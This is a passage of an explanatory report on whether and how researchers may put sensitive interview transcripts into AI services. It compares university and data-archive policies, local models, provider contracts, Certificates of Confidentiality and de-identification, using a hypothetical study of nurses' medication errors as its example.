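Other institutions set different limits. Mount Sinai provides ChatGPT to its medical school but makes users agree not to send it protected health information or personally identifiable information. The University of Leeds' *Data restrictions and security* allows personal data only in exceptional cases, on systems the university hosts, and with authorisation from a research ethics committee. Indiana University approves its licensed chatbots only for research data it classes as public. For its most sensitive data, it approves a separate service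 that offers models in the university's own data centre and OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud. Indiana's restrictions therefore depend more on the product than on whether an outside company is involved.

### Rules attached to other people's data

Researchers who reuse data collected by others have usually signed an agreement with the organisation that holds the data, and an ethics board cannot waive the agreement's terms.

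Some of the firmest rules cover health and genetic data. The National Institutes of Health's (NIH) *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) states that entering controlled-access genomic data into a public AI tool breaks the user's agreement with the agency. Even researchers who train their own model on such data may share the model only with other approved users, and must give it up when the project closes. In December, NIH (2025) asked for comments on a broader policy. According to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*, it would require controlled access for more kinds of data, including health and financial information.

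UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers from entering individual participants' data into publicly available generative AI, directly or indirectly. This includes posting the data to a public code repository, where an AI company might collect them. The *Code of Conduct* (2026) of the All of Us Research Program, a large American health study, prohibits users from giving any AI tool access if it could export data on individuals. The study's data carry Certificates of Confidentiality, a federal protection that bars disclosure, even to a court, with listed exceptions. Users who violate the code risk losing their accounts and having their names published.

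Social science archives ask whether the company keeps the data. ICPSR (2024), a large archive at the University of Michigan, says that entering data into a model that retains them is redistribution, which its users have agreed not to do. With ICPSR's permission, researchers may enter public-use files into a model if their institution's licence forbids retention. Restricted files may go only into a model on an isolated machine or network. ICPSR gives Llama as an example of a model that retains data, which is misleading because retention depends on who runs the model, and anyone can download Llama and run it offline.

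ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data* lists three long-running American surveys that restrict AI use even with their public-use data, which anyone may download. NSHAP's *AI Policy Statement* (2026) prohibits platforms including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. NSHAP considers institutionally licensed models case by case.

The archives' rules give less support than their wording suggests to the strict view that sensitive data should never reach an outside service. The rules protect owners' control over their data as well as participants. The UK Data Service gives loss of copyright as one of its two main reasons for its restriction, which also covers questionnaires, though these contain nothing about participants. It often grants permission for low-risk uses. ICPSR's treatment of restricted files comes closest to the strict view.

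### What a local model involves

A researcher who accepts the strict view can still use AI by downloading a model's parameters and a program to run it. The model then runs on her laptop or a university server, so no provider receives the transcript.

The main hardware limit is memory. A model needs roughly this many bytes:

memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 7.24 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs about 14.5 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space. Storing each parameter in 4 bits makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the requirement to about 3.6 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold.

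Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, used a compressed model to interview university students by text chat. They wanted to keep confidential answers under their own control and avoid arranging a data processing agreement under European law. They also wanted the model to stay the same throughout the study, since providers can update or withdraw theirs without notice.

On the first day, the model repeated questions and in one interview produced long off-topic passages, so the team discarded four interviews and revised the system. In the 41 interviews they analysed, answers to the model were about as specific as answers to human interviewers, but the study was so small that it could have missed a difference of up to 0.75 points on a five-point scale.

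A team that runs its own model has to find and fix faults like these, which a provider would normally handle. Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, point out that many interview researchers have no training in the command-line tools and settings needed to do this. Their program lets researchers use gpt-oss-20b, a free OpenAI model that runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, through an ordinary chat window. Transcription may be getting even easier. *The Web-CLI* (2026) describes a version of Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-to-text model, that runs in a web browser and works offline once the browser has saved the model.

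### How well local models transcribe and code

Researchers can transcribe recordings on their own machines without losing much accuracy, if they choose the right set-up. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or invents, divided by the number spoken. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), Whisper and commercial services had effectively equal rates, though Whisper sometimes invented text during silences.

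*InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable transcription systems on 27 German survey interviews. Whisper's large model had an error rate of 44.5% on the full recordings, but 8.0% when other software first cut them into stretches of speech. By default, Whisper uses its previous output as context, so it can get stuck repeating itself during a silence. Each speaker had a separate recording, with long silences while the other person talked, so a single recording of both speakers would probably cause fewer errors.

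Every system, including the better set-ups, missed at least 13% of one-word answers and between 13% and 38% of number words. In the nurse study, a missed word could be the "no" after "Did you report it?" or the dose.

Hosted services also miss words. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation systems, Zoom's hosted service and Qwen, a model the testers ran themselves, each dropped more than a quarter of whispered words. The testers cut Qwen's share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7% by relaxing its speech detection, but they couldn't look inside Zoom's service to do the same.

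Coding results vary more from model to model. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 model configurations sort 150 invented refugee interviews by the speaker's main need. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with expert coding. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement. The team counted 0.80 or more as reliable.

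| Model, April 2026 | Can run locally | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.899 |
| Gemma 4 26B, reasoning on | Yes | 0.899 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 0.876 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0.807 |
| Gemma 4 26B, reasoning off | Yes | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.532 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 0.169 |

A good local model performed almost as well as the best commercial one, but a poor one was nearly useless. Larger models were not necessarily better, since gpt-oss-20b easily beat a Qwen model more than ten times its size. The test was easier than real analysis because each invented speaker answered one question and the models chose from nine fixed categories. Three of the study's six authors work for Kobo, which has built AI coding into its own data-collection platform.

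The nurse researcher has a harder task, which is to find themes that nobody has listed in advance. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review, describes one local model with 70 billion parameters whose themes broadly resembled those of human coders. The review contrasts it with a smaller model that Vikan and colleagues tried on data from their operating-room nurse. The smaller model missed irony and made up quotations. ChatGPT-3.5 also made up quotations in another study in the review, so the problem is not limited to local models.

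Ngo and colleagues asked four researchers to use their local program to code a five-page interview. The researchers liked its speed but found it weak at recognizing implied meaning. One reported that it picked out eight excerpts and then assigned codes to ten. For now, a small local model looks useful for finding passages but unreliable for interpreting them.

### Local does not mean secure or approved

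Running a model locally keeps participant data away from the provider but leaves the other risks. A thief can read transcripts on a stolen laptop if it is unencrypted, and a backup program may copy them to the cloud even if the model runs offline. One of Ngo and colleagues' participants worried that a downloaded model might contain malicious code, and few interview researchers could check for it.

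Data holders may also forbid local models. UK LLC, which gives researchers secure access to data from long-running British population studies, does not let them bring any pre-trained model into its secure system. ICPSR offers no language models in its secure enclaves. The UK Data Service exempts fully local tools from its rule on online tools, but users must meet every other condition of their licence.

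### Two objections

Researchers already trust outside companies with survey answers, email and video calls, so it seems odd to single out AI. The UK Data Service could be criticised for doing so, because it lets users keep effectively anonymised data on Box, Google or Amazon's cloud, where they can't overwrite the company's disks any more than they could at an AI provider.

Defenders of the strict view can reply that AI services do more than store the text. Safety software scores it, staff may read what the software flags, and on some accounts the company trains on it. Each further copy also adds some risk, even if several companies already hold one. These are good arguments against using consumer accounts, but they are much weaker if a university already stores its transcripts with Google under a contract that also covers Gemini. Defenders then have to explain why the contract is good enough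 for storage but not for analysis, and they have no convincing answer.

Bans may also lead people to use AI secretly. Compare the Cloud, a trade site, argues that this happens when a ban comes without an alternative. It reports that 66% of British IT decision-makers had banned ChatGPT on staff devices or were considering it. That figure doesn't measure what staff do under a ban, but the worry is reasonable. As an illustration, since nobody knows the real numbers, suppose a personal account is ten times as risky for participants as an institutional one. If a university bans both and more than one in ten of its would-be users turn to personal accounts, participants are worse off than if everyone had used the institutional account.

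The best way for a university to keep participant data out of outside AI services is to supply a local model that works. A doctoral student with a deadline has less reason to use a commercial app on her phone if the university's own server can transcribe her interviews overnight. A university that licenses chatbots but bars sensitive data from them and offers no alternative is relying on its researchers to follow the rule even when it slows their work.

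### The nurse study

With only twenty interviews, a researcher can follow the strict view without much difficulty. She could transcribe the recordings with Whisper on an encrypted university laptop, using a version that cuts out silences, and check every dose and every yes or no against the audio. She could then code the transcripts by hand, perhaps using a local model to find passages she had missed. She would still need an amendment, because a local model also changes the approved analysis. The model should run on a university server, because a hospital server would put the transcripts on computers belonging to the nurses' employer.

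With two thousand interviews, hand coding would be impractical and she would depend on the local model's judgement, so its weakness at recognising implied meaning would matter far more. A board might reasonably ask whether using a better model under contract is worth the extra exposure of participant data.

If a researcher enters interview transcripts into an outside AI service and later deposits them with ICPSR as restricted data, other researchers will be able to analyse them only with an isolated model. She would have trouble explaining to her ethics board why the same interviews needed less protection while she was working on them.

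## The case for approved AI services under contract

Universities already use contracts to control the outside companies that store their data, and supporters of approved AI services would do the same with AI. UC Irvine tells researchers to consider AI "a third-party vendor", though its hospital system keeps patient data out of most chatbots. Washington University in St. Louis' *Is this tool approved for use with sensitive data* describes a service that the university has reviewed and considers suitable for any university purpose, including research, and for health and student records.

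On this view, the danger comes from the terms under which a provider receives the data. A transcript is exposed when the provider trains on it, stores it or lets staff read it, and a contract can restrict all three. It can also make the provider pay for a breach. A provider that broke the contract would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its university customers. The university's lawyers and security staff would judge the terms, which a doctoral student is poorly placed to do.

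### How a university approves a service

Before approving AI services, a university sorts its information into levels (four at the University of Michigan) according to the harm that disclosure could do. It then decides which levels each service may receive.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Examples in research |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Severe | Data under the strictest legal requirements |
| High | Significant | Sensitive, identifiable data about participants; PHI |
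| Moderate | Limited | Other data about participants |
| Low | Little or none | Published research; unpublished research data, at the researcher's discretion |

The nurses' transcripts belong in the High level because they could identify people who would be harmed if the text leaked. The Low level is easy to misapply, since a researcher who thinks of her transcripts only as "unpublished research data" might conclude that she can send them anywhere.

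The data's classification level determines which services a researcher may use. The University of Michigan's *Artificial Intelligence and U-M Data* allows only data classified as Low in services that have no contract or data agreement with the university. It also requires an agreement before sensitive data go into AI features inside other software. The university's *Protect Sensitive Data as AI Features Proliferate across Tech Industry* (2024) points staff to a guide that marks each type of data as permitted in a service, not permitted, or permitted after consultation with Information Assurance, the university's security office.

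If no approved service meets their needs, researchers can ask the university to assess another. The Institute for Research Software's *GenAI and Data Governance for Researchers*, published in Britain in November 2026, suggests that they first find out where the data go, how long the provider keeps them, and who owns the inputs and outputs. Security staff can also ask for outside audits. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* cites several standards, including SOC 2 Type 2, under which auditors test a company's security controls over a period of months. Such an audit provides good evidence about protection against break-ins, but little about what the provider's terms allow it to do with an interview.

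The university then has to buy the service. The University of Michigan's *Appropriate Use of AI Services & U-M Policy* bars staff from buying AI for institutional use with a personal card, and only the central purchasing office may buy a service that will handle data classified as Moderate or above. Faculty at UC Irvine cannot sign contracts for the university, so a professor there who clicks "I agree" on a provider's website has not obtained a university contract, even if she uses her university email address.

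Review takes time. A Michigan State University researcher who planned to use ChatGPT on survey responses described extensive back-and-forth with the ethics board, the IT governance office and the staff responsible for student records.

### What the contracts bind a provider to

A data processing agreement is the contract that European and British law require when a company handles personal data on an organisation's behalf. The company must follow the customer's documented instructions, keep the data secure, hold its subcontractors to the same duties, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The customer's instructions determine how soon the company deletes data before then. Even with this agreement, the university still needs a legal basis for using the data in this way. The Institute for Research Software warns that entering personal data even into a tool the university provides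 may first require a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

A business associate agreement is narrower because it protects only PHI. HIPAA requires one before an outside company handles PHI for a hospital or other covered organisation. The agreement limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. OpenAI's version also prohibits training on the data, according to the hosting company Aptible. In the nurse study, PHI means information about patients. A nurse's account of giving a patient the wrong dose is not health information about her, so the agreement might protect only the patient's information.

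A business associate agreement does not guarantee deletion either. OpenAI (2026) lets API customers process PHI only if they have zero retention or an arrangement called modified abuse monitoring, which keeps most customer content out of the misuse logs. Customers with either arrangement may use certain listed functions for PHI "even if data is retained".

A data use agreement sets out what a recipient may do with data. HIPAA requires one for a "limited data set", which is health information without names and other direct identifiers but often with dates and towns. The recipient must promise not to identify or contact anyone in the data. Researchers who get data from an archive or a hospital often sign a data use agreement, and their university's contract with an AI provider does not release them from it. UC Irvine also wants privacy and confidentiality terms agreed with AI companies, because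 the companies may save and reuse what researchers enter. Every AI contract there must include a separate appendix on data security.

Zero-retention terms deal with the provider's stored copy, at least for the models and functions they cover. They don't by themselves oblige the provider to compensate anyone or report a breach, and they don't affect copies the university keeps. A board would want them alongside one of the other agreements.

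Liability clauses mostly protect the customer. UC Irvine insists on the right to require vendors to defend and indemnify it, which means covering its costs if someone else sues. If a nurse lost her job because of a leak and sued the university, that clause would help pay the university's lawyers. The nurse is not a party to the contract and usually could not enforce it. She still benefits indirectly, because a provider that has to pay for leaks has a reason to prevent them.

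### Certificates of Confidentiality

A court order generally overrides an ordinary promise of confidentiality. American research can have stronger protection under a Certificate of Confidentiality, which rests on a federal statute. NIH (2017) made Certificates automatic for all research it funds that collects or uses identifiable, sensitive information. It issues no separate document, so researchers and their institutions have to determine for themselves whether they hold one. Researchers without federal funding may apply for a Certificate.

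The statute, *Research and investigations generally* in the U.S. Code, forbids the holder to give identifiable, sensitive information to anyone not connected with the research. The holder may disclose it if another law requires disclosure, if the participant consents, if the participant's medical treatment requires it and the participant agrees, or for other research under the federal rules. In legal proceedings, the holder may disclose it only with the participant's consent. All copies are permanently immune from legal process.

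Under the law on Certificates of Confidentiality (CoCs), information is identifiable if there is "at least a very small risk" that someone could combine it with other sources to deduce who the person is. This is much broader than the Common Rule's test, which is whether the investigator can readily find out who the person is. NIH's *Information Protected by a CoC* adds that protection depends on whether information is identifiable, however mundane it is. Twenty interviews from one hospital would almost certainly qualify, even without names.

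A researcher who holds a Certificate of Confidentiality and pastes a transcript into a personal chatbot account may break federal law, because the provider does not appear to be connected with the research. A vendor under contract to the university is more likely to count as connected, but it also takes on duties. NIH requires Certificate holders to make sure that outside investigators and institutions who receive copies of covered information understand that the statute binds them. UC Irvine applies this to contractors and online platforms, which must give the information the same protection against compelled disclosure.

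A prosecutor who learns of the study might subpoena the AI provider instead of the university. The provider's lawyers would have no way of knowing that a Certificate of Confidentiality covers the files, and standard terms commonly let a provider disclose data when the law requires it. The statute makes the transcripts immune, but someone has to raise that immunity before the provider hands them over. A contract for covered data should therefore identify the data as covered, require the provider to notify the university of any demand immediately, and forbid it to comply until the university has had a chance to respond.

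Lawyers have rarely tested certificates of confidentiality in court. *Certificates of confidentiality* (Wolf, Ram and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, in which a Dr Newman refused to give photographs of methadone clinic patients to the police and was held in contempt before a higher court upheld the protection. In a North Carolina case, a trial court ordered that lawyers for both sides receive research records to argue an appeal. The appeal court later withdrew the defendant's access, but the lawyers already had the records.

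Wolf and colleagues argue that the statute creates a true legal privilege, which only a criminal defendant with an exceptional need might overcome. Their reading of the wording is persuasive, but they also report that university lawyers have preferred to rely on other arguments or release redacted data because they feared losing and setting a bad precedent. The institution holds the Certificate, so its lawyers decide whether to rely on it. An AI provider's lawyers would have even less reason to defend a study's data in court, because they would not know the study.

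### Michigan's form and guidance

In May 2026, the University of Michigan's review boards added questions about AI to their application that connect the university's approval of a tool to the review of a particular study. On the relevant page, *Standard Study Information* (2026), researchers first tick how they use AI. Transcribing a team meeting is a supporting task if nobody discusses sensitive or identifiable information about participants, but transcribing an interview counts as analysis. Researchers who use AI for more than supporting tasks must answer four further questions.

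Researchers name the technology, with the model and version where applicable. They then choose its source from three categories:

- **U-M AI Tools**, which the university's own IT service supports.
- **Commercial or public products**, which include both services that Michigan licenses, such as Gemini, and tools open to anyone.
- **Other tools**, which the research team or its collaborators have developed.

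The middle category includes both a personal ChatGPT account and the university's Gemini licence, so it doesn't show whether a contract exists. A reviewer has to look at the last of the four questions, whether the tool is approved for data this sensitive. Researchers can't treat a tool as approved unless Information Assurance has been consulted. Under the looser University of Michigan guidance that accompanies the form, people who plan to use a third-party tool are to consult that office "as needed".

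The remaining question is whether the system is "adaptive", meaning that it updates its model from new data, feedback or use. This question is a rough way of asking about training. Michigan's help text describes most free platforms, including ChatGPT, as adaptive. None of the form's AI questions covers data retention, so reviewers need to raise it themselves.

Michigan expects more detail in the study protocol. Researchers should describe what data they will collect, enter, generate or combine, and how the data reach the system. They should justify each type of data and confirm that they are using the minimum necessary. They should also state what they will share with outside tools, on what conditions, and whether the system will use participants' data for training or improvement. In the nurse study, the researcher would have to explain why finding themes with a model requires the ward and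 the date.

The guidance bars researchers from submitting personally identifiable or sensitive information to third-party or public AI tools unless the university has approved the tool for that class of data and has a suitable data protection agreement in place.

Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* have a similar structure but are less strict. They recommend approved tools for the lower two of the university's four data levels and allow them for the upper two "when necessary for education, business, or research", a condition that a researcher could stretch to cover almost anything. The guidelines are stricter about protected health information. Before sending it to a commercial tool, researchers need the ethics board's approval, an IT risk assessment and, where applicable, a legal review.

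At Teachers College, Columbia University, if the IT office has not already approved a tool, the researcher must take it to that office before the board will approve the study. Reviewers may also ask for the tool's privacy statement and pass it to the IT office or the college's lawyers.

### When people misread an approval

Researchers can easily assume that approval for one class of data covers all data. The University of Michigan counts its licensed Gemini among the services that meet its standards for some sensitive data. But the university's *U-M GPT, U-M Maizey, and U-M GPT Toolkit Services*, written for its medical centre, approves those three in-house services for electronic protected health information and excludes Gemini and Claude. A researcher who remembers only that the university has approved Gemini could send it hospital records.

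Approval can also depend on which part of a product researchers use. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* approves the university's ChatGPT Education for sensitive data. In OpenAI's desktop program, however, the centre approves the Codex coding agent for sensitive data, the ordinary chat only for less sensitive data, and the Work agent only for public data. The centre also warns that vendors may add features before its staff have reviewed them.

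Old web pages make this worse. The University of Michigan's *Generative AI Resources* describes the in-house services as suitable for Moderate data and states that the university has no contract with any AI provider. Other Michigan pages contradict both statements, so this page is probably out of date, but it has no notice saying so.

Defenders of approval can fairly reply that these are labelling problems. Michigan's form ties approval to the sensitivity of the data in each study, and a reviewer can compare the researcher's answer with the university's guide. This comparison works only if the researcher names the exact product and the reviewer checks it. Washington University's assurance that its tool suits "any university purpose" makes such checks less likely, and it could mislead a researcher whose data came from an archive that bans AI use.

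### Standard terms and personal accounts

The view assumes that a university can get the contract it wants. The University of California has ten campuses and can bargain, but a small college will probably have to take the provider's standard terms. Whether a customer can sign an agreement at all also depends on the product. OpenAI offers no business associate agreement for ChatGPT Business, and offers one for ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu only to customers whose accounts its sales team manages. If OpenAI turns down a proposed use, only customers working with that team can ask it to reconsider. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* does not include Edu in its list of eligible products. A board should therefore ask to see the signed agreement, because the product's name does not show what the agreement covers.

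Standard terms offer some protection. OpenAI's business terms exclude customer data from training by default, and a customer can sign a business associate agreement for the API without an enterprise contract. Small colleges might also buy AI services together, as Ohio's universities do with library licences. But if a college cannot get terms that suit High data, this view does not justify sending such data anyway. Its researchers can therefore do less with commercial AI than researchers at a large university.

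A personal account at the same provider has none of this protection, even if it runs the same model. UC Tech News' *Four Privacy Considerations that Make AI Worth Bringing to Campus* notes that staff paste confidential files into personal accounts because doing so is quick and the tab is already open. Without an institutional agreement, they have no assurance that the vendor won't train on the files or sell the data. Columbia's medical centre tells staff to look for the university's logo at the bottom left of ChatGPT, and to stop if it is missing. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on researchers remembering to check.

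A harder problem is that the contract doesn't limit what the university itself does with the data. The University of Bristol's *Privacy & Compliance* advises staff to enter as little personal data as possible even in approved tools, because anything they type into Copilot can be subject to legal processes, including freedom of information requests. Columbia's medical centre may monitor how its staff use AI. This matters little for most studies, because the university already holds the data, but it does matter for studies of the university's own staff.

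### The nurse study under contract

If the nurse researcher worked at Michigan, she would class the transcripts as High and look for a service approved for sensitive, identifiable research data. U-M GPT looks promising because the medical centre accepts it for PHI, which is also classed as High. She would still need to check the guide's entry for her own type of data. The medical centre's terms forbid automated workflows, which might rule out a program that submits the transcripts one after another. She has only twenty transcripts, so she could paste them in by hand.

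Her amendment would list the model, report the consultation with Information Assurance, and explain that the recordings and the list linking codes to names stay off the service. She would remove dates, wards and other details that the coding doesn't need. If NIH funds the study, she already has a Certificate. Otherwise she should apply for one, because prosecutors have taken an interest in nurses' errors before.

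One difficulty would remain if the twenty nurses work at Michigan's own medical centre, because their employer would control the AI service. The board would have to confirm with the IT service that nobody who manages the nurses has access to stored conversations.

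## The case for treating de-identified data as low risk

Some reviewers want ethics boards to check first whether the data could identify anyone, because a leaked transcript can harm participants only if someone recognises them. If nobody could trace the transcripts to a person, they argue, it matters much less how long the provider keeps them or who reads them, and a long inquiry into the provider takes time without protecting anyone. The Common Rule excludes non-identifiable information for similar reasons.

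Boards also have limited time. A reviewer who spends an afternoon on the hosting arrangements for anonymous survey comments has less time for a study in which a chatbot advises cancer patients. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires review of all research that uses AI, even without human subjects, though most such projects may qualify for exemption. People who would assess the data first would consider much of that review unnecessary.

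### An Emory reviewer's test

The clearest statement of this view is an August 2026 webinar for study teams, *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026). Chuan Huang, a radiology professor who has reviewed studies for Emory University's board since 2016, presented it as a personal perspective and not as Emory policy. Huang argues that a study needs separate AI review only if the AI adds a risk to participants that ordinary review doesn't already cover. An AI issue becomes the board's business if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

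1. Does it affect participants, for example through their privacy, their safety, their care or their eligibility for the study?
2. Could it change what the board requires or decides, such as where the team may handle the data, what participants are told, or whether the study goes ahead?

In Huang's simplest example, researchers use a model to outline brain tumours on old MRI scans. The model runs on an Emory server, doesn't learn from the scans, and produces measurements that only the researchers use. If it outlines a tumour incorrectly, the error affects the research but not the patient's treatment. The answer to the first question is therefore no, and the board doesn't need an AI specialist. The board still reviews the use of identifiers and any data sharing as usual.

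The answer could change if the team sent the same scans to an outside company. A head scan can show the shape of a face, so unless the team had removed whatever could identify the patients, disclosure might affect them, and the board might restrict where the team can process the scans.

For outside services, Huang first asks what data the team will send. If the data are identifiable, the team should confirm that the institution has approved the service for them, and the board generally shouldn't repeat the security office's technical review. If the data are "credibly de-identified" and the outputs don't affect participants or their care, Huang considers an outside model usually low risk, and the board generally doesn't need details of the hosting, the API or the vendor. UW-Madison (2026) likewise tells study teams to determine how their data are classified before they use any AI tool.

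Huang warns that reviewers may still ask how a team established that its data were de-identified. They are especially likely to ask about MRI images, ZIP codes or other detailed locations, and data from which an AI tool removed the identifiers. A team that uses such a tool should explain in its application how it will check the output before using or sharing it. Huang also calls an approved service the safer default even for data that researchers believe they have de-identified, which is sensible because they could be wrong.

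None of Huang's examples is an interview study, but the test is easy to apply to the nurses. The codes a model assigns won't affect their care or jobs, so the only issue is disclosure. If the transcripts include names, both answers are plainly yes. If they don't, the answers depend on whether the transcripts are credibly de-identified, and Huang sets no threshold for that.

### Boards that make de-identification a condition

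Other boards require researchers to de-identify data but don't offer lighter review in return. Frostburg State University typically lets researchers enter only anonymous and de-identified responses into generative AI. Researchers must also tell participants about the AI, explain why its benefits justify the added risk, and use a secure service that won't train on the responses. They may not upload sensitive information or anything that could seriously harm the participant or the university if it became public.

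Huang's approach and Frostburg State's rule differ on this last condition. Under Huang's approach, a nurse's account of a fatal error could be low risk once nobody can trace it to her, but at Frostburg State it would probably still count as sensitive, so the researcher could not upload it. The stricter rule limits the harm if de-identification fails, but it also prevents some uploads that would have hurt nobody.

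Lehigh University asks researchers to de-identify data whenever possible and to describe the method in their application. They must remove metadata such as file names, timestamps and locations. Lehigh warns that even then, AI tools may infer personal information from patterns in the data. Researchers must still use an approved service and tell participants about the AI.

Northern Kentucky University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Human Subjects Research* (2025) goes further, requiring researchers to de-identify personal data before using AI and to ensure that AI models cannot re-identify anonymised data. Researchers could hardly guarantee the second requirement for a commercial model they cannot inspect.

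A form from NC State (2025) distinguishes "re-identifiable" from "de-identified" data and bars re-identifiable data from generative AI tools. If the nurse researcher keeps a list that links code numbers to names, her transcripts may count as re-identifiable. The University of Washington has moved furthest from Huang's position. Since August 2025, it has required board review for some medical AI research on de-identified data that previously needed none, because someone could re-identify the data.

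### What changed in the Michigan State application

Michigan State University published Hala Sun's account of using ChatGPT on students' survey answers. Sun found that promising to remove identifiers didn't make ethics review quick. The revised protocol described ChatGPT as an outside tool and stated that Sun would anonymise the answers, enter no personally identifiable information and report only combined themes.

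The consent form changed in the same way after comments from the university's IT governance office. The first version told students that AI-based tools might analyse their responses. The second named ChatGPT and OpenAI, described the responses as anonymised, and repeated the promises about identifiable information and combined themes.

Because the responses were anonymised, Sun could argue that they fell outside the federal law on student records. Sun still had to go through the IT review, and the board received the revised application with the IT office's approval letter attached.

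The new wording is clearer, but some of it protects students less than it seems to. A promise to report only combined themes limits what the researcher publishes but not what OpenAI receives. The word "anonymised" also doesn't specify how the researcher will anonymise the data. The final consent form was better on this point, because Sun committed in it to reviewing the answers and redacting private details about the course, instructors and students before submitting them.

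### Preparing the nurses' transcripts

Removing details from a survey comment may take seconds, but an interview contains far more of them. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data* warns of "jigsaw identification", in which someone recognises a speaker by combining individually harmless details. It recommends replacing specific details with meaningful descriptions, keeping the replacements consistent across files, and logging each change. If every name becomes "X", a later reader can't tell whether the colleague who made a mistake is the one who reported it.

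These invented examples show the kinds of changes the nurse researcher might make.

| Detail | Original | Prepared version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "I told Denise straight away" | "I told [senior colleague 1] straight away" |
| Ward | "on the burns unit" | "on [a specialist ward]" |
| Date | "on 14 February" | "that winter" |
| Rare event | "the night the generators failed" | "during a disruption at the hospital" |
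| Turn of phrase | "I was busier than a one-armed juggler" | "I was very busy" |
| File name | Interview_Maria_burns.docx | P07.docx |

Dates need particular care because other people may have a record of the same event. In *Sensitive qualitative data and pseudonymisation*, training slides from the Swedish National Data Service, Savran (2026) suggests replacing an exact date with a season or a year. A phrase such as "three days after the public inquiry" needs the same treatment, since anyone can look up the inquiry's date.

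Rare circumstances are harder to disguise. One ChatGPT-produced example in Savran's slides changes "the only Arabic-speaking pediatric nurse in town" to one of few multilingual paediatric healthcare workers in the area. The new version would hide her identity from a stranger, but a manager with one Arabic-speaking nurse on the ward would probably still recognise her.

Colleagues can also recognise someone by how they talk. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* (Gowie, Tsakalaki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 sources on sharing transcripts. According to one, a minor detail, such as a favourite phrase, could reveal the speaker to an insider while meaning nothing to the researcher. Some sources recommend asking participants, or people like them, which details would identify them. Others suggest "intruder testing", in which someone tries to identify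 the speakers from the prepared text. The review found no systematic evaluation of such strategies, so it is unclear how much they reduce the risk.

A file can still contain real names after researchers de-identify its text. Savran lists author names, folder paths, comments and tracked changes among the places where they may remain. Drawing a black box over a name in a PDF can leave the text underneath intact. The safest course is to copy the finished text into a new plain-text file and upload only that.

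All this editing affects the analysis. Suppose a nurse explains that she was the only nurse on the ward that night and made a mistake because nobody could check the dose. The staffing level helps identify her, but it is also the cause of the error, which is what the study is about. The researcher might keep the staffing level and remove the ward and the season. The researcher has to make choices like this throughout each interview, and they require knowing the subject well.

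It also takes time. If each of the twenty transcripts were about 9,300 words long, like the operating-room nurse's interview that Vikan and colleagues analysed, reading them all once at 150 words a minute would take about 21 hours. That is manageable when the model saves weeks of coding. Reading two thousand interviews once would take more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, so a large study would need software to do most of it.

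### How often automated tools miss identifiers

Researchers judge these tools mainly by recall, the share of identifiers in a text that a tool finds, and the best recent results are high. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested several tools on intensive-care nursing notes containing 889 identifiers. Burkin's own program, which combines a local language model with older methods, missed 10, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed 597.

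Burkin ran the Privacy Filter with its default settings on nursing notes written in clinical shorthand. In invented medical queries, the filter found 70% of identifiers. Its result on the nursing notes is still worrying, because OpenAI reportedly runs this filter on ChatGPT conversations before contractors read them.

Commercial models also miss some identifiers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of the identifiers in 100 notes from a children's cancer service. Many of those it missed were local terms, such as abbreviations for the hospital and the names of its buildings. The people who prepared the answer key had also overlooked some local terms, including codes for operating rooms. When Palacios and colleagues described the missing types of identifier in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61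 local terms it had missed. The nurse researcher could similarly list every ward name and nickname used at the hospital in the model's instructions.

Conversations may be harder to de-identify than clinical notes. In *Redact or Keep?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested de-identification tools on transcripts of online maths tutoring. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 77% of identifiers on a platform with short sessions but only 39% on one with longer sessions. It found at least 94% in other sessions from the same platforms, which were chosen because they contained confusing names. A single test therefore does not reliably predict how well a model will do on the next batch. A local system found about 98% on both platforms in the main test, but the researchers had trained it on transcripts from those platforms.

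The evidence closest to the nurse study comes from workplace interviews. In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026), a small local model found over 91% of sensitive details, including indirect ones such as job roles. It found more than the human reviewers did but also flagged more harmless text. The comparison used only ten transcripts from each of two studies, so the exact figure is uncertain.

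Even a very good tool can miss identifying details in most sets of interviews. Suppose each nurse's transcript contains 60 such details, and a tool finds 98.9% of them, as Burkin's did on the nursing notes. If the misses are independent, the chance that the tool misses nothing in a given transcript is 0.989^60, or about 51%. Across twenty transcripts, it would miss about 13 details. If it found only 95%, it would miss about 60, and fewer than one transcript in twenty would be clean. Many of the missed details, such as a stray date, would be harmless on their own, but one could be a surname.

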